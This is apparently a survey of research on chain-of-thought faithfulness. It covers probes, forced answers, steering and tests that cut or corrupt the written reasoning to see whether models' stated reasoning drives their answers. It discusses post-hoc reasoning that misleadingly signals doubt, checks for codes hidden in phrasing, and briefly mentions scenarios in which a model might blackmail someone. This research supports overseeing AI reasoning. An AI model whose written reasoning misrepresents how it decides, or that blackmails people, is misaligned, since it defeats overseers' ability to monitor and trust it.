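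In one example, the lens missed an answer that was already in the written reasoning. Qwen 2.5 14B had to find the minimum of an expression. In one step it wrote a proof that the expression is at least 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0. In the next step it wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1. The model had already written out the mathematical work when the probability was still 0, so the lens was probably detecting the answer token itself rather than knowledge of the solution.

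Li and colleagues also cut chains at confabulated steps and forced the model to answer. The answers were right 7.8 percentage points more often than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than after a cut one or two steps away. But in each chain they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, which favours that cut. The advantage over a nearby cut was about 8 points on logical deduction, and there was none on MATH-500 (competition problems) or GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues suggest that on those harder problems the model was still working out the answer when the chain was cut.

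### The sentence that settles the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the commitment point sentence by sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and problems from AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition.

Suppose the chain C has *n* sentences. After each sentence *i*, the researchers cut the chain and forced an answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in that answer, measured by the probability of its first token, and let *p*₀ be its confidence with no chain at all. The commitment point *i*\* is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

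$$i^{*} = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\ (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence is 0.10 with no chain, then 0.15, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.92 after each successive sentence, the third sentence is the commitment point because it produces the largest rise, 0.70.

A large rise may not last, so the forced answer could still change after the sentence this definition picks out. That seems to have been rare. After *i*\*, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-chain and full-chain levels in every chain, and the forced answer nearly always matched the final one. However, the paper defines *p*ᵢ in two ways. In the main text it is the confidence in whichever answer is currently most probable, and in an appendix it is the probability of the final answer's first token. Only the appendix's definition guarantees that the largest rise is towards the final answer and not towards a guess that the model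 later drops.

The rise was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the commitment point varied mostly by model. It came after 13% to 23% of the chain for gemma-4-26B, depending on the problems, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, stopping when a trained probe detected the commitment point would have cut a median of 48% of the chain, so the point came around halfway or earlier.

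Before settling on a final answer, models often had some confidence in other answers. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains were more than twice as long when they passed through at least one such guess as when they went straight to the final answer. The guesses also recurred when the model attempted the same problem again, so they seem to reflect features of the problem rather than random variation.

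### Redundant with what?

Scalena and colleagues excluded every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without a chain, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining chains, the model could not yet reach the correct answer silently when it began to write. Something that happened during the early part of the chain made it possible to answer, and the later steps are redundant with that part.

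This redundancy differs from the kind Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU-Redux. A model that writes "7 times 8 is 56" may not need the line, because it could have reached the answer silently. If it works through a long multiplication in writing and then checks the result by another method, the check is redundant because the written multiplication already gave the answer. Cutting the check would leave the answer unchanged, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model could have done the multiplication silently.

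The filter may also explain why the two papers disagree about what matters most. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues emphasise the model family. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions each model could answer immediately, and so lost the easy end of the range, where difficulty should have the most visible effect.

To test whether the early steps affect the answer through their written content, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer again. The table gives the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

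| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the commitment point | Altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer clearly depends on the early numbers. If the early text had only given the model room for silent computation, as a row of dots might, changing a few digits should have mattered far less.

Some of the difference between the two columns, though, must come from how much of the chain the researchers kept. When they altered early numbers, they kept only the chain up to the commitment point, so the model had no unaltered copy of the reasoning to use. When they altered later numbers, they kept the whole chain, including the intact early part, which was enough by itself to produce the answer.

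In the right-hand column, altering the late steps at 50% changed the answer in 28% of runs, so these steps don't fit Scalena and colleagues' description of them as "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products with no effect on the answer. Perhaps the end of the chain often restates the result, and the model copies the altered version. Either way, the late text was redundant, but the model used some of it. Scalena and colleagues also warn against concluding that the late text is useless to the model, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

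### Commitment in an agent's decisions

Even the same model need not commit to an answer in a single jump. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it wrote a chain of reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down. They forced a choice at many points in the chain and defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

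The forced choice settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, within the range that Scalena and colleagues found for this model on quite different problems. In 753 of the decisions, the model also wrote explicitly that it would make a particular move. The forced choice settled before that statement in all but one of these, typically 523 tokens earlier.

But the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the chain to 0.92 in the last quarter. A smooth average could hide sudden jumps at different points in different chains, but six changes per decision look more like gradual settling. One possible reason is that a maze often has several equally good moves, so the model can switch between them without choosing a worse one, whereas a competition problem has one right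 answer.

An answer that settles early can still be wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the chain of reasoning and stayed ahead.

### Does "wait" mean that the answer is still open?

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, let me reconsider" or "Oh, I see now". If a model writes these while its internal answer never changes, the chain misleadingly suggests doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where a chain backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They then separated out R1's most confident chains on MMLU-Redux, the 215 of 522 in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

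The confident chains had 0.020 such moments per step, and the others had 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the rates were similarly split, at 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract states that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a great deal, but this overstates a roughly twofold difference. A fair number of apparent second thoughts occur in chains where the probe is confident throughout.

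Written reasoning sometimes coincides with a real change in the model's answer. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer was about 90%. After R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, both the text and the probe switched. On a question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, even though the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

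Across whole sets of chains, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between reconsideration and shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and the results varied substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted as large.

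Scalena and colleagues instead counted sentences beginning with "wait" or "but", and found them about as common after the commitment point as before it. These words alone are therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is still open. Their finding is compatible with the other result, because Gemini was told to mark only genuine changes of course, while the word count includes every habitual "but".

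### Stopping early as evidence of redundancy

If a model has settled on its answer, stopping it there should barely reduce its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending R1's chain once the attention probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. In their more detailed results, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, while stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50% and also kept 97%.

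Scalena and colleagues cut the reasoning short and had the model itself answer. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first sign of commitment shortened the chain by 39% and kept 89% of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five such signs in a row shortened it by 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length did much worse, because the commitment point varies from chain to chain.

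Early stopping applies the deletion test to the end of a chain, so it can't distinguish redundant text from idle text either. It also doesn't show why the text was unnecessary. On MMLU-Redux, R1 often had the answer before it wrote anything, so most of the text that early stopping cuts was probably unnecessary because the model had reached the answer silently. In the chains that Scalena and colleagues kept, the text was unnecessary because earlier writing had already settled the answer.

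Unnecessary text is also much easier to identify afterwards than while a model is writing. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (November 2026) tested stopping rules on two small distilled R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, solving MATH-500 problems. An ideal rule, given the correct answers so that it could stop each chain at its best point, saved 39% of tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points. On the smaller model, they also tested 44 rules that don't need the correct answers. Every rule that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

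### The answer now and the answer at the end

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two probabilities at any point *t* in a chain of reasoning. The commitment, π*ₜ*, is the probability that the model's answer is correct if it stops now. The verdict, Φ*ₜ*, is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would have a 75% chance of being correct in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would improve the odds of a correct answer in the first chain and worsen them in the second, so the verdict alone isn't enough to decide whether to stop.

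The two quantities also behave differently over time. A perfect forecast of the end already allows for everything that is likely to happen on the way, so its next change is never predictable. The quality of the current answer can drift in a predictable direction. If *bₛ* is the expected change in π at step *s*, then

$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the ways the chain could continue from *t*. In words, the advantage of stopping now equals the accuracy the model can expect to lose by continuing.

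The distinction matters for the earlier experiments because a forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped at that point, while Boppana and colleagues trained their probe to predict the final answer. A probe could learn which answer a model usually reaches on a certain kind of question, and so predict it before the model would give that answer if stopped. The two methods did sometimes give different results. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, even though the model was getting closer to its final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted in the middle of a calculation may produce something plausible from that calculation instead of its best answer. A forced answer can therefore change without any lasting change in which answer the model favors.

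Zhou and colleagues measured how often further reasoning makes a correct answer wrong. They took 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model already answered correctly when forced to answer, and let it continue reasoning four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations ended correctly at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

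The researchers then inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, claiming that the earlier reasoning contained an error and giving a wrong answer as the right one. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue, it ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

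To recover, the model may have rechecked the problem in writing or gone back to the sound reasoning before the inserted false correction. Either way, it needed the rest of the chain. Without the false correction, that text would have looked unnecessary, because the model already had the right answer before writing it.

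## Does a readable answer show that the model has decided?

Suppose a probe reads "B" from a model's activations halfway through its written reasoning, and the model later answers B. The model may have already settled on B. It may only have been leaning towards B, and later text could still have changed its answer. Or it may just have been about to write the letter "B" while going through the options. The probe's success is consistent with all three, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

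| What the probe may be reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A settled decision | The reading stays the same to the end, and neither contrary text nor steering changes the answer any more |
| A leaning or guess | The reading predicts the answer better than chance, but later text often overturns it |
| A word about to appear | The reading matches whichever candidate the model names next, even one it goes on to reject, and fades afterwards |

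There is also a chance that the activations encode "B" and the model makes no use of it.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, and its results do not feed back into the model's computation. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) regards this disconnect as a main limitation of the method, because a good score shows only a correlation between the activations and some property.

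In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted the information a probe finds in a model to test whether the model uses it. They studied BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a simple probe to detect a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's activations, and repeated this until no such probe did better than always giving the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

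A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. A probe could identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, 92% of the time, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. So BERT needed part-of-speech information but apparently not phrase boundaries, though both were readable. This is also a deletion test, however, so the loss would not show if BERT had a second source for phrase boundaries.

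Language models that write out a chain of thought can also hold the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model chose among about 50 candidates, and when it chose wrongly, a probe still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used patching, which is stronger evidence than probing because the model itself has to produce the answer from the copied activations. Activations sufficient for the right answer appeared even in chains that ended in a wrong answer, though more sparsely than in correct ones.

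*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. On a bracket-matching task, a probe read the number of open brackets from Gemma 2 9B's activations with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got 0.0% of the problems right. However, knowing the number of open brackets is only part of the task, and a score of exactly zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

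Steering can also change a model's output when probes fail to read the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports this in five of 72 pairings of task and model, in each of which three different probes had failed.

### What the probe contributes

A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the linear probe's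 score there is better evidence about the activations because that probe was less able to memorise labels.

A probe can also exploit a token's position in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying the activations at a given token would produce the right answer. Copying from early tokens works more often than copying from late ones, so a probe might only be recognising how far along the chain a token is. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, so they were picking up more than position.

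The visible text is another shortcut. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in the usual setting where a model writes out its answer, ten simple features of that text did at least as well as probes on the activations.

### The word about to appear

Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon, in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, asked whether answer probes pick up this signal. They trained two probes of the same design on the same activations. One predicts the candidate the model names next, *M*, and the other predicts the model's final answer, *A*.

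Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with a written chain. In each correct chain that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, the researchers took the token just before the first such mention. At that token, *M* and *A* always differ.

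Chance also differs for the two probes. With *K* candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/*K* of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would score 1/(*K* − 1). The emission gap subtracts each baseline before comparing the probes:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{acc}(A) - \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

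Here 𝔼 is the average over puzzles, since *K* varies.

| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |

In Qwen, the probes read the next mention almost perfectly but could barely read the final answer, if at all. The researchers also tested how well a probe could read the final answer at different points in Qwen's conclusion. Its accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer there. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A decision should not become harder to read once the model has written it down, so this probe was mostly reading the coming word.

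To check whether the final-answer probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to Qwen's activations. The probe's accuracy was 22.1% without the signal, 24.9% with the signal at a thirtieth of full strength, and 31.7% at a tenth. But the model may encode its answer along a different direction, to which the probe could be less sensitive.

The model may also not have decided yet. The probe could not read the answer to these puzzles at the end of the prompt, and a model naming its first wrong candidate is probably still working on the puzzle. The experiment shows that a probe can score high by reading the next word, but not that it would miss an answer the model had already reached.

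### Where the final answer is easier to read

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues found the opposite. They ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on 467 MMLU questions and used attention probes like that of Boppana and colleagues to predict either the model's final answer or the next option letter in its reasoning. They tested the probes at every reasoning token where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. They measured each probe's lift, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common letter. At one layer, the lift was 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and 23.0 for the next letter. At a deeper layer, it was 57.6 and 17.3.

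The final-answer probe tracked the model's own answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter only 11.5%. Its predictions also did not depend on a letter in the chain, because its lift was already 40.2 points before the chain had mentioned any option. The lifts for the final answer and the next letter are not directly comparable, since the final answer is fixed throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing and is harder to learn. But that difference does not explain why the probe could predict the final answer so well before any letter appeared.

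Han and colleagues say they cannot identify what reverses the order, because the model, the task, the choice of tokens and the probe all changed between the two experiments. They tried to test two models on the same two tasks, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth under the new set-up, which left no valid results for that half of the comparison. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also gave a stronger reading of the final answer than of the next mention at one layer. The same model had shown the opposite order on DecisionDepth, so a difference between models probably isn't the whole explanation. Perhaps MMLU's recall questions more often have an early answer to read.

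They tried to find out what the model uses by steering Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that the probe associated with a different candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, and none of the 400 answers changed. Because the method failed there, it cannot show anything about earlier tokens, so they drew no conclusion from it.

In an exploratory test, researchers replaced one layer's activations just before the model mentioned one candidate with those from just before it mentioned another. The next mention switched to the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random token. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The activations seem to affect which candidate the model mentions next but not its final answer. However, activations just before a word are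 bound to affect that word, and the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

### How far ahead an answer is readable

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer at every token of the chain of thought on 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a Qwen 2.5 7B model that they had trained on the tasks. In one task, Parity, the model goes through a sequence, counting how often a given digit occurs, and then says whether the total is even or odd. After the second-to-last digit, the probe was right 51% of the time in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, it was right 94% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 97% in the smaller model.

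Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" horizon. On Parity, though, the answer becomes readable exactly when the count is complete, so the probe may be detecting more than the next word. The models also did little better than guessing on this task when they had to answer without a chain of thought. They seem to have no silent route to the answer, so a probe can't find it until the model has written out the count.

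On MMLU and on commonsense questions, the probe picked up the answer near the start of the chain. These early readings were less accurate than the model's direct answers. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough "gist" produced by pattern matching, but an imperfect probe would also make the readings less accurate.

They then used the probe to decide when to skip the reasoning. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, Qwen3-32B had to answer at once. With a strict threshold, this skipped 16.2% of chains on the commonsense questions, 12.4% on MMLU and none on Parity. Across all tasks, it skipped 2.8% of chains on average and lowered average accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, which is roughly one extra error per hundred skipped chains. A confident early reading therefore picks out questions for which the silent route is enough. The result doesn't show whether that route would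 also have determined the answer if the model had gone on to write a chain.

### A guess that later text can overturn

A model can repeat an early answer several times and still change it later. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) forced two reasoning models to give an answer every 64 tokens as they worked on competition mathematics problems. On one problem, a model gave 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Across 684 chains of reasoning, the first answer on which successive readings agreed was right 27.5% of the time, while the final answer was right 85.2% of the time.

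Mo and colleagues also forced an answer twice at the same point, with differently worded requests. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time near the end. If the model had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, both wordings should usually have produced it. Many early forced answers are therefore placeholders produced by the request itself. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same problem, because asking for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

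Probes avoid the request, but they can still detect a leaning rather than a decision, like the Python 2 answer that Boppana and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 abandon. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to measure such leanings directly. They restarted Llama 3.2 3B many times from each token of a reasoning chain to estimate the probability of each final answer, then trained a probe to predict those probabilities. The error was 0.11 using Llama's own activations, 0.19 using those of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text, and 0.85 when always guessing the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available from the text alone, but Llama's activations held some additional information about its likely answer. The test covered only ten questions.

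Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to tell a temporary guess from a final answer. In gpt-oss-20b, temporary guesses had a fairly high average probability of 0.69. On MATH-500, the probe detected the commitment point within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's chains and 62% of gemma-4-26B's. Guesses and final answers therefore seem to differ internally, although a phrase such as "so the answer is" could account for part of the difference.

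### What steering adds

When steering changes a model's answer, it can show that the model uses the steered direction, but it also shows that the answer was still open to change. Zur and colleagues tried to steer Llama towards another answer at each token of its chain of thought. On a question about a bookseller's profit, this often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of that chain, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked better where the model was more likely to reach it without steering, with a correlation of 0.57. The drop in success after "loss" suggests that the written reasoning helped to fix the answer.

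Esakkiraja and colleagues reported reversals of tool-calling decisions. These reversals are better evidence that the early signal matters than a probe score is, but they are poor evidence that the model had already settled those decisions.

Failed steering is harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues could read GPT-OSS 20B's answers on anachronisms, but steering hardly changed them. The model may not have used that direction, its answers may already have been firm, or the steering may have been too weak, as it was in Han's failed check. To support the claim that the model had decided, researchers would need to show that the same steering changes answers earlier in the chain but not later, and that contrary text also stops changing them. The five smaller models that Cox and colleagues tested don't meet that last requirement on anachronisms. Their answers could be read almost perfectly, but a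 misleading chain overturned more than half of them.

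## What happens to the answer when the written steps are removed or altered?

Researchers can also change the words of the chain and see what the model answers, instead of reading or steering its activations. Most tests of this kind are based on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. They tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains were short, averaging four sentences.

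In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence and made the model answer. In the inserted mistakes test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error. The researchers then deleted everything after that sentence and let the original model finish the chain and answer. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four, which is 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose another wrong answer, 4.67%.

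They summarised each test as an "area over the curve". If *m*(*f*) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model keeps a fraction *f* of its original chain, then

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

This is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over every place where the researchers could cut the chain or plant the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | AOC, chain cut | AOC, mistake inserted |
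|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
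| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having a chain changes the answer over 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How often the answer changes has little to do with how much the chain improves accuracy. On LogiQA, cutting the chain often changes the answer, yet the full chain adds only one percentage point of accuracy. Perhaps the model's confidence is low on those questions, so any change to the text can change its answer.

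When cutting the written steps rarely changes the answer, Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of "post-hoc" reasoning, written after the conclusion is fixed. But the answer would also rarely change if the model used the written steps and could reach the same answer silently without them. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to check how the model reached its answers.

On all eight sets, inserting a mistake changes more answers than cutting the chain does. This would be expected if some steps are redundant, since a model can make up for a missing step and still be misled by a false one. But the comparison is imperfect because the model writes the rest of its chain afresh after a mistake, with some randomness, so some answers would change even if the inserted sentence were correct. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found a much larger difference when altering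 mathematical reasoning given to 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, while skipped steps reduced it by about 10%.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain with dots, in strings up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, so the benefit of a chain for this model came from what it had written and not just from the extra computation. When another model paraphrased the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on a code hidden in the phrasing.

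### Why larger models seemed to rely less on the chain

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They describe this as reasoning becoming less faithful as models grow. But models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from a chain, so the trend doesn't hold across all sizes.

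They suggest that a larger model can often predict the answer confidently without a chain. They tested this on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. The answers with and without a chain agreed more often for larger models and, at a given size, for easier sums. This supports their explanation, but they used the deletion test again, which can't show whether the larger models also use their chains.

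### Truth against consistency

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the essay with the imagined experiment about the language of Paris, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. The model must then give either the true answer or one consistent with the mistake. A model trained to be honest has good reason to give the true answer, but the test counts that as unfaithful. The model would never have written the mistake itself, so its response may reveal little about the reasoning it does write. The objection also explains the effect of model size, because larger models can answer more questions as easily as the one about Paris and so more often detect the mistake.

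The essay compares this with self-repair, a well-known problem in research on the internals of neural networks. When researchers alter one component, a later one often compensates and the output stays the same. They don't conclude that the altered component was doing nothing, and nostalgebraist sees no better reason to conclude that about a chain of thought.

The part of the objection about truth and consistency applies more to some tests than to others. The imaginary subject regains control only for the last word. Cox and colleagues' misleading chains put a model in nearly the same position, because it had to answer immediately after them. Lanham and colleagues let their model continue after one false sentence, so it could have written "no, it is 24%" and carried on without contradicting a finished argument. Later designs that let the model continue have the same advantage.

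The concern that inserted text is foreign to the model is harder to address. *Thought Branches* (2025) does so by resampling. The researchers kept the chain up to some point, had the model write the next sentence many times, and picked out versions that expressed the meaning they wanted to test. They compared this with inserting sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. They tested sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern, in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the model's actions, while the resampled ones had larger effects, more consistently in one direction.

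Tests that insert sentences the model didn't write can therefore understate how much the chain affects the answer. But resampling works only for sentences the model might realistically write. A capable model may never produce "7 times 8 is 46" in any practical number of tries, so planting errors remains the only way to create a conflict on questions that are easy for it.

### Changing the chain and changing the instruction

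A low score on Lanham's tests doesn't show where else the answer comes from. In 2024, Bao and colleagues tried to find out by changing the chain while holding the instruction fixed, then changing the instruction while holding the chain fixed. They changed the chain by supplying a correct one or by replacing the numbers in the model's own chain with random digits. They changed the instruction by rewording it ("Imagine you are a detective...") or by adding a sentence that suggested a wrong answer.

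The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022 and 2023, on six-digit addition, three-digit multiplication, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The first row comes from a separate experiment with a different prompt.

| Condition | Addition | GSM8K | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 96.2% | 30.0% | 54.2% |
| Its own chain | 78.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% |
| Correct chain | 76.8% | 100% | 63.8% |
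| Own chain with random digits | 76.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Own chain, instruction reworded | 53.2% | 74.2% | 48.8% |
| Own chain, wrong answer suggested | 22.8% | 74.6% | 41.2% |

On addition problems, giving the model a correct or corrupted chain of reasoning doesn't significantly change its accuracy, but suggesting a wrong answer greatly reduces it. Bao and colleagues classify this pattern as a common cause, in which the model explains its answer instead of reasoning towards it. In a separate check of the chains, 65% of GPT-3.5's responses had a correct sum despite a faulty chain, often one in which the model had picked out the wrong digits to add. The share was 74% for GPT-4.

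However, GPT-3.5 gets 96% of the sums right without a chain and fewer than 80% with any of the three kinds. Writing a chain, or the prompt that asks for one, seems to interfere with the model's silent calculation, even though the digits in the chain hardly matter.

The pattern is reversed on GSM8K, where random digits in the written steps lower accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and changes to the instruction have no effect. Bao and colleagues classify this as a causal chain, in which only the written steps affect the answer. On multiplication, random digits reduce accuracy to zero, and suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction lowers it from 64.2% to 48.8% even when the model is given a correct chain. They classify this as full connection, in which both the steps and the instruction affect the answer.

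The causal-chain label for GSM8K is too strong, though. Rewording an instruction leaves the numbers in the question intact, so a silent route from those numbers to the answer could go undetected under all of these changes. The first row of the table suggests that such a route exists, since GPT-3.5 solves 30% of the problems without a chain. With random digits in its chain, it solves 1.8%. So on at least 28% of the problems, it could apparently have found the answer silently but gave a wrong one when its chain was corrupted. The same reasoning gives 54% for multiplication. These results fit either overdetermination with a stronger written route or a silent route that the model uses only when it has no written chain.

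Bao and colleagues also chose alterations that made the answer more likely to depend on the written steps. They first tried swapping names and shuffling the steps, but the models typically ignored the altered chain and started a new line of reasoning, so the researchers settled on methods that kept the models following the altered chain.

### The follow-up on reasoning models

In 2025, Fu and colleagues extended the work to reasoning models. They tested five reasoning models and five ordinary models on six tasks each, giving 30 model-task pairs per group. The answer depended on the chain of thought and not on the instruction in 63% of pairs for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary ones.

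Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of training. The three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fitted the causal chain on half of their tasks, no more than an ordinary Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which fitted it on five tasks out of six, had both gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward when its final answer is correct. When Fu and colleagues applied this training to a 3-billion-parameter model, the number of tasks that fitted the causal chain rose from one to four. The model had mainly become harder to mislead. Suggesting a wrong answer had less effect than before, while the average effect of corrupting the chain did not rise.

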